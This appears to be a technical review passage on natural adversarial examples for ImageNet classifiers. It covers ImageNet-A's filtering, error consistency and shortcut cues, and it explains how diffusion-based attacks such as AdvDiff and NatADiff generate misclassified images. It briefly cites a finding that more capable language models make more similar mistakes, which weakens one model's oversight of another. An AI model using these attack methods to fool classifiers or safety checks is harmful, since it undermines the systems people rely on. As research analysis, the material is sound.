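| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
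|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After the two ResNet-50 filters | 8,925 |
| After the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

Filtering with the networks removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs. The cap of 15 photographs per wrong label then removed most of the rest, leaving a shortlist of 1,452 that still covers at least 97 different wrong labels. The last cut mainly reflects the labour involved, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that they could have selected hundreds more with more time. About one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs entered the set.

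### Accuracy in 2019 and now

Ordinary classifiers usually classify at least 90% of ImageNet's own photographs of these 200 classes correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, and random guessing would get 0.5%. The classifiers in the table were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and none of them was used in the filtering.

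| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.2% |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 19.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% |

These figures are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes PE-core, a family of vision transformers trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. The largest version scored 92.6%, slightly above the estimate for people, and SigLIP 2, also trained on captioned images, scored 90.5%. Both worked "zero-shot", meaning they compare a photograph with written descriptions of the classes and need no ImageNet labels.

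Training a simple classifier on top of such a model gives similar results. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.0% for PE-core, 84.6% for SigLIP 2 and 86.9% for DINOv3 itself, which was trained on images without captions. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) reports 88.1% for a mid-sized PE-core using only 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class.

The same 7,500 photographs fool DenseNet-121 about 98% of the time and the largest PE-core about 7% of the time, so a statement that natural adversarial examples transfer well is incomplete unless it names the classifiers. The newer figures warrant caution because some of the strong models may have seen some of these photographs, or others taken on the same occasion. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that training images collected from the internet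 may share their origin with ImageNet-A.

### Selection and optimisation

Unlike PGD, which alters images to cause errors, filtration only selects images that a classifier already gets wrong. DenseNet-121's result on ImageNet-A therefore reflects an overlap between its mistakes and those of the trained network used to filter the images.

If a classifier gets 10% of ordinary photographs wrong, and its errors are independent of ResNet-50's, it should by chance misclassify about 750 of the 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. DenseNet-121 misclassifies about 7,340 of them, or 98%. With a base rate of 10%, its excess error is about 88 percentage points.

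The proper base rate is probably higher than 10%, because ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups and the downloads were more varied. The filter discarded a photograph if even one crop out of twenty was classified correctly, yet it kept 11% of the dragonflies, so each ResNet-50 must have been wrong on at least 11% of them under an ordinary single-crop test. DenseNet-121's error on the unfiltered downloads would give the proper base rate, but Hendrycks and colleagues report only accuracy on ImageNet photographs as a reference. Even a base rate of 30% would leave an excess of 68 percentage points.

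A large excess doesn't require two networks to share a peculiar flaw, though. It arises whenever some photographs are harder than others for everyone. Let p_A be the probability that a network trained like A gets a given photograph wrong, and p_B the same for B. If the two networks err independently once the photograph is fixed, then

P(B errs | A errs) = E[p_A · p_B] / E[p_A] = E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B) / E[p_A]

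where the averages run over the pool. The first term on the right is B's base rate and the second is the excess error. Selection can concentrate a covariance that already exists in the pool, but it can't create one.

Suppose 90% of photographs are easy, with an error rate of 2% for every network, and the other 10% are hard, with an error rate of 80%. Each network then gets 9.8% of all the photographs wrong. Among photographs that A gets wrong, B's error rate is 66%. Among those that both A and a third network, C, get wrong, B's error rate rises to 80%, because almost all of them are hard. Filtering with more networks would not raise it above 80%.

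Reaching 98% must have required a pool containing photographs that nearly every ImageNet classifier of the time got wrong, and a filter that was good at finding them. The ten crops and the 15% limit probably helped a lot, because they removed photographs that one network only just got wrong and a slightly different network might well get right. Pixel attacks that use random resizing or search for flat regions rely on the same idea.

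Selecting photographs with one model can also overfit to that model, but the effect here is small. Li and colleagues measured 0.00% accuracy for the standard ResNet-50 and 2.17% for the newly trained copy. The filter only accepts or rejects each photograph, so it can fit the quirks of one network far less than PGD can.

But the transfer rates for the two kinds of image are also calculated on differently selected sets. The pixel-attack benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues includes every image, even those on which an attack works poorly. ImageNet-A includes only the photographs that passed its filter, which for dragonflies was one in a thousand. An attacker who made a thousand PGD images, tested each on ten crops and a second network, and published only the most stable one would presumably report much better transfer too. This filtering accounts for part of the gap between natural and pixel-bounded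 images, so a fair comparison would filter both sets or neither.

### How often models make the same mistakes

ImageNet-A shows the overlap for an extreme selection of photographs. For ordinary test sets, the usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set it out as follows. Let c_obs be the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be

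c_exp = acc_A · acc_B + (1 − acc_A)(1 − acc_B)

where acc is accuracy. Two independent classifiers that are each 90% accurate agree in this sense on 82% of images, and two that are 50% accurate agree on half. Error consistency removes this chance agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete agreement. When both classifiers have the same error rate e, a little algebra connects it to transfer:

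P(B errs | A errs) = e + κ(1 − e)

If classifiers A and B each have an error rate of 10%, a κ of 0.45 means that B misclassifies about half of the images that A misclassifies. If ImageNet-A were a random sample of ResNet-50's errors, DenseNet-121's result would imply a κ of about 0.98. But the filter selected the most stable errors, so the true κ over ordinary photographs could be much lower.

Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks were highly consistent with one another across architectures, but only slightly more consistent with people than chance. Later models agree with people somewhat more. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a test set of unusual image distortions, reports consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. So a network's mistakes on photographs predict people's mistakes poorly and other networks' mistakes much better.

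People also differ in which photographs they misclassify. Li and colleagues had two trained annotators classify the same 600 photographs from a cropped version of ImageNet-A. The first annotator got 123 wrong. The second got 47 of those wrong (38%), compared with 23% of all 600, which gives a κ of about 0.18. The classifiers did worst on the photographs that both annotators missed and best on those that both recognised, so some of the difficulty is shared by people and classifiers.

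κ becomes awkward when one model is much better than the other. Suppose A gets 10% of photographs wrong, B gets 2% wrong, and every one of B's errors is also an error of A's. The overlap could not be larger, yet κ is only 0.31, and a test set made from A's errors would fool B just 20% of the time. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's consistency with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%, for much the same reason. One remedy, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions, is to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow. PE-core's good score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't show that its remaining errors differ from those of older networks. It may just make fewer.

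Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If one network takes a dragonfly for a banana and another takes it for a skunk, they are both wrong and κ goes up. Goel and colleagues replace c_obs with the probability that the two models give the same answer, summed over all possible answers o and averaged over the test items:

c_obs = average of Σ_o p_A(o) · p_B(o)

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" measures how similar language models' mistakes are, after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. It reports that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, and describes this as a danger when one model has to check another. The result concerns multiple-choice questions in text, so it doesn't establish a similar trend among image classifiers, but it makes it unsafe to assume that better models err more independently. ImageNet-A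 can't reveal such a trend either, because it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified and so excludes errors that only newer models share.

### Shortcut cues

Classifiers may share errors because they learn the same shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that often appears with a class in the training photographs but doesn't define it. Cows usually stand in green pastures, so a network that treats green pasture as evidence for "cow" will do well on most test photographs. It will fail on a cow at the beach, and perhaps label an empty field "cow". Any network trained on the same photographs could learn the same shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues made this argument about faint pixel patterns, and it also applies to features that people can see.

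Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such failures after looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. They also misread features of the object itself. A network might mistake thin radiating lines for a harvestman, the long-legged relative of spiders, or a digital clock for a keyboard, or rely too much on colour. In successive frames of an alligator swimming, the prediction jumped between unrelated classes, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The network seems more likely to have lacked good evidence for any class than to have relied on a shortcut.

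Such observations suggest an explanation but don't test it. Li and colleagues examined it more directly with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction. They ran it on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs with ResNeXt-50, which classified 6 of them correctly. For about 70% of the errors, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object. The network called one stingray a volcano with 88% confidence, apparently because of the ground around it. These maps are only a rough guide to what a network computes, and 100 photographs is a small sample, but the results indicate that the network often based its wrong answers on the background.

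A more direct test is to show a classifier the cue without the object. In 2023, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for directions in the final features of a trained ImageNet network that raise the score of a class. They had people check which of these respond to something other than the object, then collected real photographs that contain only the cue. A classifier may label a hummingbird feeder with no bird near it "hummingbird", or graffiti "freight car". They assembled such photographs for 100 classes and found that many other ImageNet classifiers made the same mistakes.

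A shared wrong label is better evidence of a common cause than accuracy on ImageNet-A, which treats all wrong answers alike. Two networks might both misclassify a dragonfly for unrelated reasons, but they would rarely both label a graffitied wall a freight car unless both had learned to associate graffiti with freight cars. Targeted transfer provides the same kind of evidence for pixel-bounded perturbations.

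Reliance on texture seems to explain fewer of the errors on these photographs than is often assumed. Convolutional networks rely on texture less when they are trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained with such images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Yet when Hendrycks and colleagues tried this kind of training, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by only 0.13 points. Either texture is a minor cause of these errors, or the networks that relied on it less had nothing better to use instead.

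### Background, object size and wrong labels

If misleading backgrounds cause the errors, helping a network find the object should fix many of them. Li and colleagues tested this by turning classifiers into object detectors, which propose boxes around possible objects and classify what is in each box. They used the class of the highest-confidence box as the detector's prediction. They trained the detectors on ImageNet photographs annotated with boxes, and retrained ordinary classifiers at the same larger image size for comparison.

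| Network | Classifier, 224×224 | Classifier, 800×600 | Detector, 800×600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% |
| ResNeXt-101 with attention blocks | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% |

Locating the object tripled ResNeXt-101's accuracy. The version with attention blocks, which reweight a network's internal features, gained less because its accuracy was already higher, and the two versions ended up about equal. Li and colleagues suggest that attention already reduces some of the errors caused by backgrounds.

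The detectors had an advantage besides location, since they trained on the 200 relevant classes with boxes that the classifiers never saw. Another of their experiments removes most of that advantage. They had an unchanged EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional classifier, classify the 20 most promising boxes proposed by a separate detector. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, a smaller gain, and more than half of the photographs were still misclassified.

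Cropping to a box also enlarges the object, so these gains could come from the larger object rather than the missing background. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw boxes by hand. Classifying only the contents of each box, scaled up to the usual 224×224, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. When they kept the object at roughly its original size, accuracy was 16.94%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from removing the background and about one third from enlarging the object. Doubling the size of each input brought accuracy to 27.03%.

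ResNet-50 is a slightly unfair choice for this test because the set contains only photographs that it misclassifies, so almost any change could raise its accuracy. A newly trained copy scored 2.17%, which suggests that this effect adds only a few percentage points. ResNeXt-101, which wasn't used to select the photographs, gained even more from the hand-drawn boxes, rising from 5.85% to 34.80%.

The results by object size are more informative than the average. These are ResNet-50's accuracies on the cropped photographs.

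| Longer side of the object in a 224×224 image | Photographs | Original size | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 112 pixels | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 57 to 112 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 29 to 56 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 15 to 28 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 14 or fewer | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |

Small objects cause some of the errors, and enlarging them helps, but objects of 28 pixels or fewer make up only 13% of the set. In 29% of the photographs, the object spans more than half the frame. These photographs have less background to remove, enlarging the object barely helps, and the network still gets about 88% of them wrong. The likely causes are unusual poses, partial occlusion, odd lighting and rare varieties of the object, none of which cropping can correct.

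Li and colleagues made a second test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to isolate this remainder. They removed photographs in which the object was far smaller than usual for its class and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping. They trimmed the remaining 3,286 until the object filled a normal share of the frame. The best classifier they tried, an EfficientNet-B7 that used adversarial images as extra training data, scored 49.57% on the trimmed versions and 35.48% on the same photographs untrimmed. The two annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7%. Background therefore misleads classifiers, but classifiers fell well short of people even when it was controlled.

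Resolution explains little of recent models' high scores. *Perception Encoder* reports that EVA, a vision transformer with about 18 billion parameters, scored 87.3% on ImageNet-A with 224×224 images and 88.9% with 336×336. A model that scores this well at 224×224 recognises most of the small objects at the same size at which older networks failed.

Keeping only the photographs that a network misclassifies also concentrates labeling errors, because a network that correctly names the subject of a mislabeled photograph is counted as wrong. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs showed something else, nearly all of those roughly 814 photographs would pass the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 left. The review by hand is the only safeguard against these errors entering the test set.

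The review seems to have worked fairly well. When preparing their crops, Li and colleagues removed 127 of the 7,500 photographs, or 1.7%, because they showed objects of several classes or because the volunteers could not find the labelled object. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and one labelled "lynx" also showed chairs. PE-core's 92.6% accuracy also suggests that most of the labels are right, since a model can rarely match a wrong label. Bad labels might explain a fair part of the last few points between strong models and a perfect score, but they can't explain DenseNet-121's 98% error.

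### Training data and architecture

If shared errors come from cues in shared training photographs, changing the photographs should affect those errors more than changing the network. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) provides the cleanest comparison. Facebook trained a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. An identical network trained on ImageNet alone scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A, while the Instagram version scored 45.4%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the score rose only from 79.3% to 82.2%. The largest network trained on Instagram images reached 61.0% on ImageNet-A.

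Accuracy also varies among recent models that share an architecture. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* compares base-sized vision transformers, each with a simple classifier trained on 16 photographs per class. PE-core scored 62.0% on ImageNet-A, CLIP 47.6% and SigLIP 46.1%. CLIP, an early model trained to match images with captions, was six points worse than SigLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs but slightly better on ImageNet-A. These models differ in training method as well as data, and the small PE-core also learned from the outputs of a larger model in its family, so the differences in accuracy can't be attributed to data alone.

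More training data does not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues gained 9 points of accuracy by first training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, but gained nothing by first training on photographs of places. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A itself also failed to help, leaving accuracy on the other 20% below 2%. This last result fits better with many separate difficulties, each too rare to learn from a few photographs, than with a few common misleading cues. A network trained on 6,000 examples of such cues should have learned to discount some of them.

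Architecture has a considerable effect even when the training photographs stay the same. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, accuracy ranges from about 2% for DenseNet-121 to 28% for DeiT-base and 38% for EfficientNet-B7. Some of this difference comes from training methods. Blending pairs of training images, which DeiT also does, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points, while adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy. Still, a network's errors can't depend on its training data alone.

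To build CounterAnimal, a test set published in 2024, Wang, Lin and colleagues sorted animal photographs by background. For each class, they looked for two backgrounds where a CLIP model was much more accurate on one than on the other, such as snow and grass for polar bears. Other CLIP models were also less accurate on the harder backgrounds, including models with different architectures and models trained on different collections of web images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less affected.

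The result is reversed on ImageNet-A, where ImageNet classifiers fail and models trained on web images do well. Both sets of photographs transfer best to models trained similarly to the one used to select them. Neither set shows that one family is more robust in general. A ranking of models by accuracy on a filtered set depends partly on which model was used for filtering, and photographs selected with CLIP can reverse a ranking based on photographs selected with ResNet-50. CLIP models also share a training objective, so CounterAnimal separates the effects of training and architecture more clearly than those of training data and objective.

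Orhan's experiments allow a rough comparison of natural and pixel-bounded images on the same two classifiers. He made ten-step PGD images on ResNeXt-50, with a budget of about 15/255, and tested them on both versions of ResNeXt-101. The images raised the ImageNet version's error by 9.4 percentage points and the Instagram version's by 3.9. On ImageNet-A, the two versions' error rates were 89.8% and 54.6%, so the photographs transferred far better, even after a generous allowance for ordinary errors. However, plain PGD is a weak attack for transfer, and its failed images were not filtered out.

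A 50-step white-box PGD attack with the same budget reduced the Instagram version to 0.1% accuracy, about the same as the version trained on ImageNet alone. Training on a billion extra photographs had corrected a large share of the natural errors and made perturbations from another network less effective, but it gave almost no protection against perturbations made for the network itself.

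## How diffusion models generate natural-looking adversarial images

Collecting photographs that a classifier gets wrong, as was done for ImageNet-A, is slow. With a generative model, an attacker can produce misclassified images on demand and choose the true class, the wrong class and the surrogate classifier.

The methods differ in how much of a source photograph they keep. NCF, which unlike the others does not use a diffusion model, changes only the photograph's colours. DiffAttack makes small edits, and ACA can alter the content. AdvDiff and NatADiff start from noise instead of a photograph.

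### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, its developers take a photograph x_0 and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = α(t) · x_0 + β(t) · ε

The timestep t sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at the last timestep, usually 1,000, it is almost entirely noise. A neural network ε_θ learns to predict the noise in the mixture.

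To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise and the sampler removes some of it. The early steps settle the layout, and the late ones add fine detail. Each prediction also gives a rough estimate of the finished picture, which comes from rearranging the formula above:

x̂_0 = (x_t − β(t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α(t)

Some samplers add a little fresh noise at every step. The DDIM sampler can work without it, so a given starting noise always leads to the same image. It can then run in reverse, turning a photograph into noise that will roughly regenerate it, which researchers call inversion. Most of the attacks below use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model that runs the diffusion process on a compressed form of the image, its latent code. A decoder turns the finished code into pixels.

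Guidance steers the sampler towards a class y. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of log p(y | x_t), the log-probability that a classifier gives to y, at each step. It needs a classifier trained on noisy images. Classifier-free guidance needs only the diffusion network, which makes one prediction with a text prompt for y and one without. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + ω · v_y, where v_y = ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, t)

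With ω = 1 this is simply the prediction for the prompt. Higher values make the picture follow the prompt more strictly.

### Recolouring a photograph

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, describe NCF, which gives a photograph new colours that are plausible for what it shows. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions such as car, mountain and sky. For each of 150 kinds of region, NCF has a library of 20 colour distributions from real photographs. It draws one at random for every region in the picture and blends them, in proportion to area, into a single target distribution. One linear map then moves the photograph's colours towards that target:

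x' = T(x − m) + m'

Here x is the colour of a pixel, m is the photograph's mean colour and m' is the target's mean colour. T is a 3×3 matrix that gives the photograph's colours the same spread and correlations as the target's.

NCF uses the surrogate only to help choose the map. It draws 50 target distributions and keeps the one that raises the surrogate's loss most. It then adjusts each of the nine entries of T by up to 0.2, in 15 gradient steps with momentum. It repeats the whole search ten times and keeps the best result.

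Every pixel goes through the same map, so shapes and edges stay in place even though pixel values can change by far more than any usual budget allows. The final adjustment has nine free parameters, compared with 150,528 for PGD, which leaves little room for overfitting to the surrogate. Images that Yuan and colleagues made with NCF on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19, another convolutional network, 72.1% of the time. The older colour attacks they tested reached at most 46.9%, and VGG-19's error on the clean photographs was 11.4%. On ResNet-18 itself, NCF was slightly weaker than those older attacks.

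### Editing the latent code

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack. It inverts a photograph part of the way to noise, adjusts the resulting latent code by gradient descent, and denoises it again. The adjustment minimises a sum of three losses:

L = a · L_attack + b · L_transfer + c · L_structure

L_attack is low when the surrogate misclassifies the image. L_structure helps preserve the layout by comparing the diffusion network's self-attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another, with those of an untouched copy.

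L_transfer targets the diffusion model itself. When the prompt is "dog", the network's cross-attention map shows which parts of the image respond to that word, usually the dog. L_transfer is the variance of this map, so reducing it spreads the response evenly over the whole image. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as an implicit second surrogate, trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and hope for an effect similar to that of an ensemble attack.

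If the inversion is shallow, the latent code still fixes most of the image and the attack can change little, but a deep inversion can lose the image's original content. DiffAttack uses a fairly shallow inversion, so the remaining steps mostly fill in detail. Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text prompt's embedding instead of the latent code, but those images transferred poorly.

ACA inverts the photograph all the way to its starting noise z_T and adds a perturbation δ there:

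δ = argmax L( f(D(R(z_T + δ))), y )

R is the full denoising process, D is the decoder, f is the surrogate, and y is the true class. A change to the starting noise affects every later step, so it can alter objects and surroundings as well as texture. Computing exact gradients would require backpropagating through the entire denoising process. ACA avoids this with an approximation called skip gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) lists skip gradients and DDIM inversion as ACA's two main components.

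Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, used LPIPS, a distance between the internal features that a neural network computes for two images, to measure how far such attacks move an image from its source. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average distance was 0.237 for DiffAttack, 0.416 for NCF and 0.725 for ACA. NCF scored higher than DiffAttack although it leaves every shape in place. DIM, the pixel attack with random resizing, scored 0.411, so on this measure noise spread over the image changes it about as much as recolouring it throughout.

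### Why a standard classifier's gradient hides the attack

Song and colleagues made their unrestricted examples with a GAN, an earlier kind of image generator. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that GANs are too sensitive to changes in their input, so an attack often distorts the picture or turns it into a picture of the class the classifier was meant to mistake it for. A diffusion sampler lets the attack make many small changes instead of one large one.

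AdvDiff samples an image of the true class y with classifier-free guidance. After each step it adds the surrogate's gradient for the adversarial class ỹ:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | x_{t−1})

Here σ_t² is the variance of the noise at that step, s is the guidance strength, and p_f is the probability that the surrogate f assigns. After generating an image, AdvDiff also shifts the starting noise along the gradient from that image and samples again. It does this for five rounds on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, AdvDiff succeeds 99.8% of the time.

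If the true class is "burger" and the adversarial class is "banana", guiding a diffusion model with a standard classifier usually produces an ordinary-looking burger with a faint pattern in its pixels, rather than a burger with visible banana-like features. Collins and colleagues attribute this to how the classifier is trained. In ordinary classifier guidance, the classifier is trained on noisy images, which works as a mild form of adversarial training. A tiny pixel change can't easily raise its score for "banana", so its gradient favours visible features. A standard classifier lacks this protection, and imperceptible changes to a picture of a burger can make it predict "banana". The diffusion network moves the sample towards a natural-looking burger, while the classifier's gradient moves it towards the nearest image that the classifier labels "banana", so a burger with a small hidden perturbation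 satisfies both.

The timing of the guidance makes this more likely. A standard classifier does not work on the very noisy images early in generation, and Dai and colleagues found that guidance was ineffective at that stage. By the time the classifier's gradient is useful, the layout has settled and only fine detail can still change. When Collins and colleagues reimplemented the method with Stable Diffusion, they applied the gradient only in the last fifth of the process (t ≤ 200).

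Both groups' measurements fit this account. Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS distance of 0.03 for AdvDiff and a structural similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical, apparently relative to images sampled without the adversarial gradient. Collins and colleagues tested a classifier that averages its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each image. On ResNet-50, this reduced the success rate of their AdvDiff images with random target classes from 99.6% to 35.2%, and that of PGD from 99.4% to 14.5%. AdvDiff's success rate should have fallen much less if its images visibly contained the target object, such as a banana.

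The remaining 35.2% is close to the 31.4% average for the same images on eight other classifiers. PGD images from the same surrogate raised the error of those eight by less than two points over clean photographs. If AdvDiff's perturbation is also a faint pattern specific to ResNet-50, it should not transfer much better, and most of the 31.4% would be errors that classifiers make on Stable Diffusion's pictures without any attack. This is plausible because the prompt is only a class name, and "crane" could produce a bird or a machine.

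### NatADiff step by step

NatADiff is designed to add visible traces of the adversarial class to an image, like the misleading cues in naturally misclassified images. Collins and colleagues' conference slides use an example in which the true class is a bee and the adversarial class is an ostrich. Ordinary guidance steers the image towards a bee, a second prompt steers it towards a combination of a bee and an ostrich, and the surrogate classifier's gradient steers it across that classifier's decision boundary.

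At each timestep, NatADiff gives the surrogate classifier the estimate x̂_0, decoded into pixels, instead of the noisy x_t. The estimate lacks detail at first, but it looks enough like an image for the classifier to produce a useful gradient much earlier than it could from x_t. NatADiff starts using that gradient at t = 700, early enough for a visible feature to form.

The surrogate then scores several transformed copies of the estimate, and NatADiff computes the gradient from the average score:

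g = ∇ log σ_ỹ( (1/n) · Σ_{i=1…n} h(T_i(x̂_0)) )

T_1 to T_n are the transformations, h gives the surrogate's scores, and σ_ỹ converts them into a probability for the adversarial class. Hidden perturbations often stop working when an image is cropped or rotated, so their contribution to the gradient partly averages out, while a visible feature's contribution remains. DIM uses a similar idea, but its pixel budget limits it to making a more robust perturbation, whereas NatADiff can add a new object or texture. NatADiff also divides g by its length, so s alone controls how strongly the surrogate influences each step.

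In early experiments, Collins and colleagues found that this better gradient did not lead to natural-looking errors by itself. They suspect that the starting noise is often too far from any suitable image, in which case the gradient pushes the sample away from natural images altogether. So they added a second prompt that names both classes, for example "ostrich and bee". The full update uses the noise prediction

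ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + (1 − μ) · ω · v_y + μ · ρ · v_both − s · β(t) · g / ‖g‖

where v_both = ε_θ(x_t, t, "ỹ and y") − ε_θ(x_t, t). The weights ω and ρ are both 7.5, and μ, between 0 and 1, divides the guidance between the two prompts. At μ = 0 the class-overlap term disappears. At the standard setting of 0.2, the true-class prompt has a weight of 6 and the combined prompt 1.5. At 0.5, each has 3.75.

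Both predictions in v_both come from the diffusion network, so for a given x_t the class-overlap term is the same whether the attack uses ResNet-50 or ViT-H as the surrogate. The term therefore cannot exploit quirks of one classifier's loss surface. It adds only what Stable Diffusion has learned about how ostriches look, and any classifier that responds to those features may make the same mistake.

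NatADiff and DiffAttack both use the diffusion model as well as a surrogate's gradient to make an image adversarial. NatADiff uses the diffusion model to add evidence for the wrong class, while DiffAttack uses it, through L_transfer, to weaken the evidence for the true class. Collins and colleagues overlook L_transfer when they say that NatADiff is the only method in their comparison that does not rely solely on a surrogate's gradient.

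Strong guidance can spoil an image, so NatADiff uses time-travel sampling between t = 800 and t = 500. It takes a denoising step, adds the noise back and takes the step again, five times in all, which gives the diffusion network several chances to correct a bad step. If the surrogate does not assign the adversarial label to the finished image, NatADiff tries again with a higher s, up to five attempts in total.

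The adversarial class can be random, but some pairs are hard to combine, such as the true class "tiger" and the adversarial class "toilet paper". The untargeted version instead uses the class whose name is most similar to the true one according to CLIP's text encoder. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raises the mean success rate from 56.8% to 68.2%. Part of the gain may arise because classifiers often confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, even without an attack.

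### What each part adds

Collins and colleagues varied the transformations and μ separately, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and choosing adversarial classes at random. Their mean covers nine classifiers, including ResNet-50. The last column excludes ResNet-50, so it measures only transfer.

| Version | ResNet-50 | Mean of all nine | Mean of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, as reimplemented | 99.6% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
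| NatADiff without transformations, μ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 48.7% | 42.4% |
| NatADiff, μ = 0 | 95.2% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| NatADiff, μ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 53.4% | 48.2% |
| NatADiff, μ = 0.2 (standard) | 96.9% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, μ = 0.3 | 97.4% | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| NatADiff, μ = 0.4 | 98.5% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| NatADiff, μ = 0.5 | 98.5% | 69.5% | 65.9% |

Averaging over transformations raises mean success from 48.7% to 56.8%, even though success on ResNet-50 falls slightly. We would expect this if the transformations suppress perturbations that work only on the surrogate.

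Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 raises the mean rate across the nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5%. ResNet-50 contributes little to this increase because its rate was already 95.2%. The other eight gain 19 points on average, as expected from guidance that doesn't depend on the surrogate. But at high μ, some images show both objects or only the adversarial one, so a classifier that outputs "ostrich" is hardly wrong. Collins and colleagues set μ to 0.2 to avoid this.

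At that setting, the class-overlap term accounts for only 4.7 points of the 17.8-point gain in the mean over AdvDiff. The rest is already present at μ = 0, so it must come from the transformations, the earlier use of the gradient, the repeated denoising or other differences in settings. The wording of the combined prompt matters little. Eight versions, such as "ostrich next to bee", gave means between 54.7% and 62.4%, with only 150 images each.

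A smaller test varied s, the strength of the gradient from the surrogate, ResNet-50, with 50 images per setting. At s = 20, the attack mostly failed on ResNet-50, which misclassified only 38% of the images, but the other eight classifiers still misclassified 33% on average. These rates are so close that the errors are hard to attribute to the surrogate. They look more like a base rate for these images, and they agree with the roughly 31% for AdvDiff. At s = 200, the other eight classifiers misclassified 63% on average, so a strong gradient does produce errors that transfer, although it reduces image quality.

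If the base rate is about 30%, the standard version's 51.8% means an excess error of roughly 20 points. A run with s = 0 and μ = 0 would measure the base rate directly.

Purifying the images with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, is another way to separate what is specific to the surrogate. DiffPure cut the success rate of NatADiff's standard version on ResNet-50 from 96.9% to 56.3%, close to its 51.8% average on other classifiers. Even with the transformations, much of NatADiff's white-box success therefore seems to depend on a fragile pattern that moderate noise destroys. The rest survives purification, which suggests that it comes from visible content or ordinary errors.

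Collins and colleagues also argue that their images resemble natural errors. They measure this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The FID to ImageNet-A is 77.3 for NatADiff with random targets and 92.4 for the corresponding AdvDiff images. DiffAttack scores slightly better, at 76.8, probably because it starts from real photographs. The untargeted version of NatADiff transfers best in this comparison, but its FID is 95.9, worse than AdvDiff's. Resemblance to ImageNet-A, at least as measured by FID, therefore doesn't explain why the images transfer.

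### Newer methods

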